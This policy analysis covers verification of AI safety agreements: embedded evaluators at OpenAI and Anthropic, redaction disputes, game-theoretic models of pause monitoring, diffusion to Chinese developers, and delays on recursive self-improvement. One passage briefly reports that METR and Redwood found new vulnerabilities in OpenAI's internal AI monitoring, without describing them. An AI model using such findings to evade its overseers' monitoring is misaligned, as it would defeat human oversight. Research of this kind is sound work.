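These tasks are useful but fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the company's most capable, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

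Assessors also have limited contact with staff. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI fired in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

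In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important gap for a rival, which could learn something from the assessments about how OpenAI's models behave but very little about whether OpenAI was keeping a shared promise.

#### The auditor in the White House Accord

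The Accord's outside auditor has a narrower role than the evaluators Amodei described. It assesses whether a company's controls work, but a company with excellent controls could still exceed an agreed speed. With no common auditor or testing method, six companies could also pass six different audits and still know little about how their rivals compare.

OpenAI says that its November agreements fulfill its commitments under the Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. The agreements can therefore satisfy the Accord without meeting what Altman promised 17 days before he signed it.

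### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who works on its premises, and can reject them over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

Evaluators' funding varies. Anthropic directly funds the work of Faculty, the first embedded evaluator it named. Faculty is the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, though companies give it free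 access to models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. But they said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

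Dependence hasn't kept METR from publishing unwelcome results. In October, METR reported that it and a Redwood employee had found several new vulnerabilities in a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. In November, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, although Amodei had called for a slowdown and the company was preparing to sell shares. These cases are encouraging, but we can't tell from them how often an evaluator has softened a finding or lost access before it could make one.

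Amodei's second essay proposes requiring embedded evaluators by law. That could make it harder for a company to remove an evaluator after a bad report. To reduce the conflict of interest further, the law would also have to let someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

### When openness exposes a party

Evaluators and companies argue about redactions partly because the same information can reassure a rival and help it compete. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) study the military version of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Two states could often save money by agreeing to have fewer weapons, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman attribute this mainly to monitoring. A state won't trust an agreement unless it can see enough of its rival's forces to know that the rival is complying, but what it sees may also make the rival easier to attack. An agreement is possible only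 if some level of monitoring gives enough assurance without making the monitored state too vulnerable.

Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, great power competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together, these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

An example with invented numbers shows how the trade-off could prevent an agreement between developers. Suppose an agreement is worth 5 to a developer, which would lose secrets worth 10 by giving a rival full access. If the loss is proportional to the access, the developer can accept at most 50%. If the rival won't trust the agreement with less than 60%, they can't agree, even though both want to. Now suppose an outside evaluator examines the developer and tells the rival only its conclusions, which halves the loss. At 60% access, the developer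 then loses 3, for a net gain of 2.

#### Whether this applies to trade secrets

The trade-off should usually be milder for companies than for states. A rival that learns a company's secrets may copy them, but it won't launch a military attack. Companies can also sue over stolen secrets and hold evaluators to binding contracts. Baker and colleagues, citing Coe and Vaynman, say leaks of trade secrets have historically been a smaller political obstacle to verification than leaks that create serious security risks.

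For many safety commitments, such as publishing a policy or hiring an auditor, a company can prove compliance without revealing how it trains its models. The trade-off between proving compliance and protecting valuable information becomes serious when that information is the evidence, as with a limit on the speed of progress. To show that it is keeping such a limit, a developer may have to reveal how fast its unreleased models are improving and why.

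METR's November report on Anthropic is the best test so far, although it was separate from the embedded evaluator program. METR worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, with access to data on training, computing and unreleased models. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgment more than is ideal.

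Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The safety argument is reasonable, since publishing the causes of a speedup could defeat the purpose of a pacing agreement. But it is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. As an embedded evaluator, METR has the right to challenge redactions publicly, which helps a little because it lets readers know that something important may be missing.

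More openness wouldn't have made every commitment checkable. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If Anthropic had promised to stay below 1.5 times that rate, even an evaluator with extensive access couldn't have said confidently whether it had kept the promise.

Using a third party also creates risks. Evaluators who hold several companies' secrets are attractive targets for hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would prevent people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it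 harder for one team to judge competitors by the same standard.

Agreements between the United States and China come closest to Coe and Vaynman's original problem. A stolen model could strengthen a military rival as well as a commercial one, and no court could force either government to pay for the damage. If both sides trusted the hardware, confidential computing might eventually reduce the risk of theft by releasing only test results.

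### Which checks have to come first

Companies can sign an agreement before every check is in place. A commitment to publish safety policies or report incidents can begin with a common format and a deadline. A commitment to outside audits also needs qualified evaluators, a shared testing method and settled rules on access and publication. Companies can improve these later, but they should agree beforehand that an evaluator may disclose which of its requests for evidence the company refused. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI already allows this. Without such a rule, a rival can't tell whether an evaluator who reported no problems saw the relevant evidence.

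Before restraint begins under a pacing agreement, the developers have to choose a measure of speed that outsiders can apply with less uncertainty than METR faced, and establish how fast each company is already moving. They also need evaluators with access to training and a safe way for employees to report violations. Otherwise a developer would give up part of its lead with no good way to tell whether the others were doing the same.

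Rivals that suspect each other of hidden projects also need to know where the chips are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above a set amount of computing. Members would locate existing chips and track new ones. Inspectors would initially have continuing physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring inside them, so even this demanding treaty could begin before that technology was ready.

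Work on some checks should begin long before an agreement because it is hard to catch up later. Inspectors can't examine training records that nobody kept. Scher and colleagues warn that chips may become harder to monitor as they spread and more suppliers learn to make them. Evaluators are scarce too. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months but has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* A sudden warning might bring in more money without quickly producing more qualified evaluators.

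Amodei's plan roughly follows this order. It starts with evaluators and moves on to limits that companies adopt together, though he says the steps can overlap. The Accord's signatories still have to produce minimum standards, which may help with audits. But those standards concern safety controls, so developers that wanted a speed limit would still have to agree on how to measure speed.

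## How fast development shortens the time for an agreement

A country that learns its rival has secretly been building better AI during a pause can restart its own program, but this does little good if the rival is already far ahead. The *response window* is the time a party has to respond to a rival's secret advance before it loses its position. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how this window shrinks during a pause and when it becomes too short to support an agreement.

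The paper models two countries, a leader and a follower, rather than companies. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote it partly to test proposals like the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. The main technical numbers are that group's judgments, and Gan chose the countries' payoffs for illustration. The dates below therefore illustrate how the mechanism works and are not forecasts.

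### How long a paused leader stays ahead

The follower starts six months behind, so it can do now what the leader could do six months ago. It advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's knowledge. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, about 11% in Gan's main case, so it helps much less as the gap narrows.

In a simplified version with constant research speed, the follower moves at *a* + *δG*, where *a* is its own research, *G* is the gap and *δ* is the share that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

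*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower is moving at 16.7 units a month, of which 3.4 come from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. At a constant speed it would close the gap in six months, but diffusion slows as the gap narrows. Halfway there, diffusion adds only 6.6 units a month, for a total of 10. Near the end, the follower has only the 3.4 units a month from its own research. It therefore needs about 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

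Gan took the 12-month catch-up time as an input from the AI Futures Project and used it to calculate that the follower depends on the leader for 81% of its initial progress. In the simplified version, the same catch-up time would imply 58% with a lag of eight months and 94% with a lag of four months.

A leader can also slow down without stopping and stay ahead, as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. At equal capability, that is about 13% of the leader's full speed. Because extra computing power brings diminishing returns, this pace takes less than 1% of the leader's computing power, compared with 50% at full speed. But the gap still narrows, so the leader would have less time to respond to a later surprise.

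In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause by the leading country alone reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, because that country moves its research computing into safety. A 12-month pause by both countries reduces it only slightly more, to 27%. The main advantage of an agreement is that it allows a longer pause, and a 24-month joint pause reduces the chance to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing the most advanced AI also ends the danger from the other's program. If it doesn't, the chance is 79% even with a 24-month joint pause.

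### When a secret advance pays

Each country in the agreement game can pause or advance. The table lists the payoffs, which are the same for both countries and don't include the cost of monitoring.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Two countries deciding whether to pause or advance AI development face a prisoner's dilemma. Gan calculates the payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one advances secretly and the other never responds. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a secret advance with no response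 is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that makes it.

Monitoring can change the choice. Suppose it would produce *m* findings a month, on average, against a country that cheats. If a finding comes within the response window of *w* months, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2. The chance of escaping is e^(−*mw*), so complying is at least as good as cheating when

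3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

This simplifies to *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383, where 2.2 is the gain from cheating successfully and 1.5 is the gain from cooperating, both measured against an open race. Gan calls the result the temptation to break out. With a window *w* of 12 months, the countries need a rate *m* of at least 0.383/12 = 0.032 findings a month.

Both countries must also find this monitoring worthwhile. It lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating, so they will accept at most 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible at the start because it requires only 0.032 findings a month.

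This deterrence is fairly weak. At 0.032 findings a month, monitoring has only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. Cheating still brings no gain on average, because a 32% chance of losing 1.5 cancels out a 68% chance of gaining 0.7. But a government that fears a successful breakout may want much better odds. To keep the chance of a successful breakout to 10%, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what they would pay for in this example.

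### How growing computing power closes the window

During the pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research. They also keep adding chips, which doubles their computing power every six months. Because of diminishing returns, their capacity for research doubles only once a year. A country that starts cheating later begins with the same AI models but more computing power, so it catches up sooner.

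| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. They reach that point at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556). The leader's visible advantage is still the same as on the first day, so a government that watched only the capability gap could think the agreement was as secure as ever.

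The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the main case | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

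Matched safety research makes cooperation less dangerous. Gan reduces the chance of catastrophe under a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and makes cheating less tempting. With monitoring at half the cost, the limit of 31.8 months comes from the pause's planned length of 36 months. Past that limit, the scheduled restart would arrive before a cheating follower could catch up, and the game no longer applies. With monitoring at twice the cost, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, which is longer than they have even at the start.

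Countries that are more alike have less time for an agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement is possible between them at the original cost of monitoring, though one could at least begin at half that cost. If the countries are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement can then hold only if that country needs a sizable lead to act decisively. If the required lead is six months, there is no agreement, and if it is 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

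The speed of AI progress before the pause has little effect on these dates. In Gan's main case, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. Doubling this to 36 months moves the last date only from 18.9 to 19.1. The window shrinks because computing power keeps growing, so an agreement that also capped the stock of chips would slow or stop the shrinking.

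### How far to trust the dates

Enough monitoring makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. As in the assurance game, both countries racing remains an equilibrium, or stable outcome, even when they can deter each other, so each still needs a reason to expect the other to comply.

The exact dates deserve little weight because, Gan says, no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The game also uses milder risks than the simulation. With the simulation's risks, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather stay paused than answer a secret advance. The leader's threat to restart therefore isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. As safety research makes a race more survivable, cooperation becomes possible at month 6.1, but it ends at month 10.4. If a full-speed race by one country carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, cooperation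 can hold only until month 0.1 at the original cost of monitoring, because the countries gain too little from cooperating.

A successful breakout may also matter less than the payoffs imply. In one simulated case, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6. Being overtaken is a disaster for the leader only if the follower can use its temporary advantage before then.

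The leader can cheat too, and Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the last date for an agreement may fall to month 12.4. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, and counts only the money spent on monitoring, leaving out the danger of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. But the countries in Gan's model can't renew or renegotiate the agreement, and repeated renewals might make cooperation easier.

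The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, a secret program takes less and less time to carry out, so checks that were adequate in the first month may not be by the twentieth.

### What this means for signing late

The 18.9-month window starts when the pause begins. Delaying an agreement doesn't use it up, because the leader keeps advancing while the race continues. In Gan's simulation of a full-speed race, the follower's catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months, which is above the critical 6.89 months. An agreement signed late could therefore hold at first, though it would start with a shorter window. The paper doesn't show that an agreement will be impossible after a certain date.

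Late signing is risky because most of the danger comes near the end. At full speed, Gan's leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only about three to cover the second. Gan assigns three-quarters of the danger to those last three months. If an unmistakable warning came at the halfway point and the countries needed a year to negotiate and set up inspections, the late-agreement chance *s* would be close to zero unless somebody slowed down first. This timing is again an assumption. The AI Futures Project's own forecasts for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

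The leader could gain time to negotiate by pausing alone. In the main case, it could pause for up to 12 months before the follower overtook it, but its lead would shrink during the negotiations. If the follower signed in the eleventh month, the two countries would be almost equal, and equal countries have the least time to respond to cheating. A solo pause therefore works better as an opening offer with a short deadline than as an indefinite wait for the other side.

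Cheaper monitoring makes the difference between no agreement and one that lasts more than two and a half years. This strengthens the case for working on inspections before a warning comes.

We can't apply these dates directly to companies. The leading American developers are closer to one another than Gan's two countries are, which suggests shorter windows. But a company that catches a rival breaking a contract may be able to stop it in court instead of having to develop AI faster.

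### How much Chinese developers depend on American releases

Gan's results depend heavily on diffusion. If diffusion supplied 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months and cooperation could last only until month 2.5. It therefore matters how much China, the likely follower, actually gains from American work.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. It compares them to a cyclist who rides in the leader's slipstream, and so prefers the word *drafting* to *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Besides distillation, drafting includes copying efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, buying training data and practice environments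 months later at a fraction of the price, and learning promising techniques by reading about them or stealing them.

The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, counting from public release. The true lag may be longer because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, and ChinaTalk's author would add about two months for this. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, based its estimate on computing power. The top American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, and based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap, or 6.5 months.

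The two parts are consistent, since 13 months minus 6.5 is close to the lag that Epoch measured. But evidence on distillation is scarce, and the institute relied partly on experiments by one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. These figures also don't test Gan's, because the 13 months are how far behind China would be without drafting, while Gan's 12 months are the time a follower would need to catch a leader that had stopped.

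If the estimate is roughly right, slower releases would set American companies back less than many people fear. Chinese developers would get new models to learn from about six months later if American companies kept building at the same speed but held each model back for another six months. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap between the two would probably survive and might even widen. Gan's model gives this some support, because halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The American companies would still lose sales, though not necessarily to Chinese rivals.

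Restricting the resources American developers can use reduces the American lead more. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing, or on the use of AI in research, to erase part of that lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing as the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing loses less ground than we might expect.

Better defenses against copying would weaken the case that delaying releases slows Chinese developers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data others can collect from its models to train their own by 90% to 99%. If this lasts, Chinese developers will learn less from each release, so delaying one would slow them less. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect coding work, because customers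 still see the code and most of the actions that produced it.

Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks the lead is even larger if the question is whether China would push the frontier by itself. Both are talking about restraint by one side, which makes an agreement with China less urgent but doesn't replace it, because a lead of seven or even 14 months eventually runs out.

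### Whether a required wait moves the race

Companies might respond to a required delay by racing for an earlier date. Qi (2026) argues this in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* using a *preemption game*, in which two companies each want to release just before the other. A model gets better and safer the longer its developer works on it, but the first to release wins the larger share of the market. Both therefore release too early, much as in the races Choi and colleagues describe.

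Qi then adds a rule that a company must announce a finished model and wait before releasing it, without improving it in the meantime. Qi concludes that companies would announce earlier to make up for the wait, so the public would get a worse model on the same date. This conclusion, which would be an important objection to waiting periods, doesn't follow from the paper's equations. A wait that applies to every company reduces the profits from going first and from going second by the same factor, which cancels out when a company compares them.

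In Qi's numerical example, the companies release at time 0.38 when there is no rule. If a rule requires a wait of 0.2 between announcement and release, the equations imply that they still announce at 0.38 and release at 0.58 with a model of the same quality, although Qi concludes that they announce at 0.18 and release at 0.38. The wait delays the release without improving the model, unless testers use it to find faults or the rule lets developers fix them. Qi acknowledges that a delay would improve quality if developers could keep working during it.

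Companies have more reason to worry about a waiting rule when only some of them join. If a company must wait to release and its rival needn't, it has to either finish sooner, with less time for testing, or reach the market second. A waiting rule is therefore easier to accept when it covers every close competitor.

### A wait before new models help build the next

Delaying a public release doesn't slow development inside the company, which can immediately use a new model to work on its successor. This became more pressing when METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The researchers estimate that the growing use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

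One of Amodei's five principles for legislation is therefore a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to improve the next generation. He wants to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. He doesn't want to ban all of it, since companies have used AI for years to filter data and make chips work more efficiently. Under his proposal, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially.

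Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own and may lengthen it later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei says even this version prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

During the wait, the company continues its research with the best model it is already allowed to use. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long the rule would delay superintelligence. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new generation of models.

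Lifland, whose group built that model, reports similar results. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their similarity isn't independent confirmation, and Lifland says his are highly uncertain.

The most common objection is that the wait is too short. Gould and Bostock point out that it wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland likes the method but wants a longer wait. He also sees Anthropic's 14-day wait as useful practice, which is fair, because a company that has never worked under such a rule doesn't know what the rule will disrupt.

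The rule may also be easy to avoid. In the estimates, Lifland generously assumes that it covers every small improvement from January 2027, while Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A developer could release a series of modest upgrades internally and argue that none was significant. An embedded evaluator would also have to check which model the researchers were actually using.

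Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes Anthropic for refusing to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do. By his rough count, a 14-day wait for each of six more generations of models would add only 84 days. His moral argument is weaker if competitors would take Anthropic's place, because a longer wait by Anthropic alone would then mostly change which company built the dangerous AI first.

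Another problem is that a wait in one country could help a rival that keeps racing. Gan simulates a similar rule, under which the leader's researchers must use the model from a fixed number of months earlier. In the simulation, the rule reduces the risk from the leader's own program from 75% to 68% if we ignore the follower. But with the follower racing, it raises the global risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most near the end, when the leader's AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up.

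This result depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If both programs finish, the same rule lowers the global risk only slightly, from 99% to 97%. Limiting the share of computing that the leader uses for research does better under both assumptions. With a limit of 2.5% and no extra spending on safety, the risk falls from 80% to 57% if the first to finish ends the danger, and from 99% to 83% if both programs finish. Lifland's group also favors limits on research computing. Such a limit spreads the delay over the whole period, but developers would give up far more than they would by waiting two months, so it would probably be harder to get companies to join.

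## Committing before the danger is visible

A cap on research computing hurts a company with many chips more than one with few, and in 2026 the companies know which group they are in. If they had negotiated before the race took shape, each would have had to allow for ending up in either group. People can often agree on a rule more easily when they don't know whom it will favor. Brennan and Buchanan used this idea in 1985 to explain how societies agree on constitutions, and called it the *veil of uncertainty*. Economists who study environmental treaties have since modeled it, and in some of their models signing early leads to worse results than waiting.

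### Agreeing before anyone knows who gains

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argue that similar countries form coalitions more easily, and that countries look more alike before they learn how a problem will affect each of them. Negotiations are therefore more likely to succeed the earlier they take place, and better scientific information can even do harm.

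*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty: Does the Veil of Uncertainty Help?*, by Finus and Pintassilgo, explains a three-country model and extends it to larger groups. In the three-country model, each country chooses how much pollution to cut. Every cut benefits all three, but the country that makes it bears the whole cost. Members of an agreement choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while a country outside the agreement considers only itself.

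Suppose that one unit of cuts, made anywhere, is worth 1 to the first country, 2 to the second and 3 to the third, and that cutting *y* units costs *y*²/2. If all three join, each cuts 6 units. The payoffs are:

| Value of a unit to the country | All three join | It leaves and the other two stay | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |
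| Total | 54 | | 29 |

Once the countries know their values, the first one leaves. No agreement between two of them survives either, so together they get 29 instead of 54. Before they know, each expects a unit to be worth 2. Each then expects 18 whether it joins or leaves, and the full agreement holds, but only because the model assumes that an indifferent country joins.

Side payments can save the late agreement. The third country gains 13.5 by staying and the first needs 10.5 to stay, so the third can pay the first enough. Signing early also helps less in larger groups. With four or more countries and no side payments, three join if they decide before learning their values, compared with two if they decide afterwards.

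The result changes again if the countries are uncertain about something they have in common. Suppose a unit of cuts is worth the same to all three, either 1 or 3 with equal probability. All three join whether they sign before or after learning the value. Each gets 18 on average if they set their cuts before learning it, and 22.5 if they set them afterward, because they can then make large cuts when the problem is serious and small ones when it isn't.

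Finus and Pintassilgo also examine a compromise in which countries join first and set their cuts after they have learned more. In all the cases they consider, the total payoff is at least as high as when countries wait to join, except when nine or more countries can make side payments.

Other researchers are less sure that early signing helps. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning. Kolstad's 2003 draft, *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that uncertainty by itself makes an agreement smaller. Learning more between joining and choosing emissions can then make the agreement larger or smaller, depending on the costs and benefits.

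Kolstad also describes conflicting historical evidence and political arguments about uncertainty. The political scientist Oran Young thought that states agree more easily while they are unsure of their own gains. Richard Cooper, who studied a long series of treaties on communicable diseases, concluded that states cooperate only after they have largely resolved the uncertainty. In 2001 President George W. Bush cited incomplete science as a reason to oppose the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, while the European Commission cited the danger of delay as a reason to act.

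AI developers face both kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about how dangerous the technology will become is mostly common to all of them, and in the models this is a reason to learn more before setting limits. Uncertainty about who will gain from a limit concerns each company's own position, and is a reason to sign early. But this second kind has partly gone, because companies already know who has the most computing power and the best AI models. They know less about which of them will first automate AI research, or whose model will cause the first serious accident. An agreement to share the cost of responding to accidents may therefore be easier to sign now than a cap on computing power.

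### When early agreement fails

Even without uncertainty, a country may refuse an early agreement because it expects better terms later. *The Timing of Climate Agreements under Multiple Externalities* (Schmidt and Strausz, 2011) models two countries that can cut emissions and invest in research that makes cuts cheaper for both. The countries can agree on cuts but not on research. An early agreement fixes the cuts before the research is done, and a late one fixes them afterwards.

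In the paper's climate example, identical countries get a total payoff of 1.73 from an early agreement, 1.50 from a late one and 0.84 from none. A country that has promised deep emissions cuts has good reason to look for cheaper ways to make them, but one that expects to negotiate later has reason to do less research, because high costs will get it a smaller share of the cuts.

A small difference between the countries can prevent the better, early agreement. Suppose one values cuts 5% more than the average and the other 5% less. The less concerned country gets 0.691 from an early agreement and 0.698 from a late one, in which it can leave more of the research to its partner. It therefore rejects the early agreement to gain less than 0.01, although the two countries together lose 0.23. Early agreement fails once each country differs from the average by more than 4.7%, while late agreement remains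 possible up to about 17%. The model rules out side payments, but a very small one to the less concerned country would be enough to secure the early agreement in this example.

Early agreement can also be worse for the two countries together. In another of the paper's examples, one country benefits only from the other's cuts, and the other benefits only from the first one's research. If they agree on the cuts first, the first country has no reason to do research, and the total is 0.38. If they wait, it does research so that its partner will agree to cut more, and the total is 0.43. Schmidt and Strausz call this extreme case counterintuitive. They also show that early agreement can succeed where late agreement fails if each country has something the other wants, so the kind of difference between the parties matters more than its size.

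By analogy, an AI company that expects to negotiate later has some reason not to develop cheap ways to monitor its own training, because without them it can object that compliance would be too expensive. An early commitment would remove that reason. But if the commitment lists exactly which safeguards each company must have, a company may stop looking for better ones that its rivals could also use.

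### Pledges that don't require an estimate of the risk

A regulator may stop development that was worth the risk if it punishes every shortcut, or act too late if it waits for evidence of danger. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting developers choose whether to pledge safe conduct and punishing only those that break the pledge. The regulator then doesn't have to estimate the risk first.

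They study this in a mathematical model of a race between two developers that lasts about 100 rounds. A safe developer pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and, in the main example, moves at speed 1.5. The first to finish wins a large prize, and they share it if they finish together. An unsafe developer loses everything it has earned if a disaster happens.

The best conduct for the two developers depends on the chance of disaster. Two unsafe developers win the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they earn more on average, despite the disasters, as long as the chance is below one third. Above about 78%, safe conduct earns enough to spread without any rules. The developers need a rule only between these two thresholds, where both would be better off safe but unsafe conduct spreads anyway.

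Han and colleagues then add pledges. A pledge takes effect only if both developers make it, and a developer can follow one of five strategies:

- refuse the pledge and develop unsafely
- refuse the pledge but develop safely anyway
- make the pledge and cheat
- make the pledge and keep it, but leave a cheating rival unpunished
- make the pledge, keep it, and punish a cheating rival by slowing it down, which also slows the punisher

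Developers who keep their pledges develop unsafely when a rival refuses to pledge, so the rival can't exploit their caution by refusing. Developers tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most. In the long run, open refusal and unsafe development dominate when the risk is low. Pledging, complying and punishing dominate in the lower part of the middle range of risk. At higher risks, most developers develop safely without a pledge. These outcomes are close to what would be best for the developers at each level of risk.

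Punishing all unsafe development, whether or not anyone has pledged, works less well than using pledges. If punishment hurts the target severely and the punisher only slightly, it suppresses fast development even when the risk is low. If it hurts the punisher heavily, much unsafe development remains at intermediate levels of risk. Pledges improve the outcome in both cases, and they also work when an outside institution does the punishing. But when punishment is inefficient, some developers pledge and cheat.

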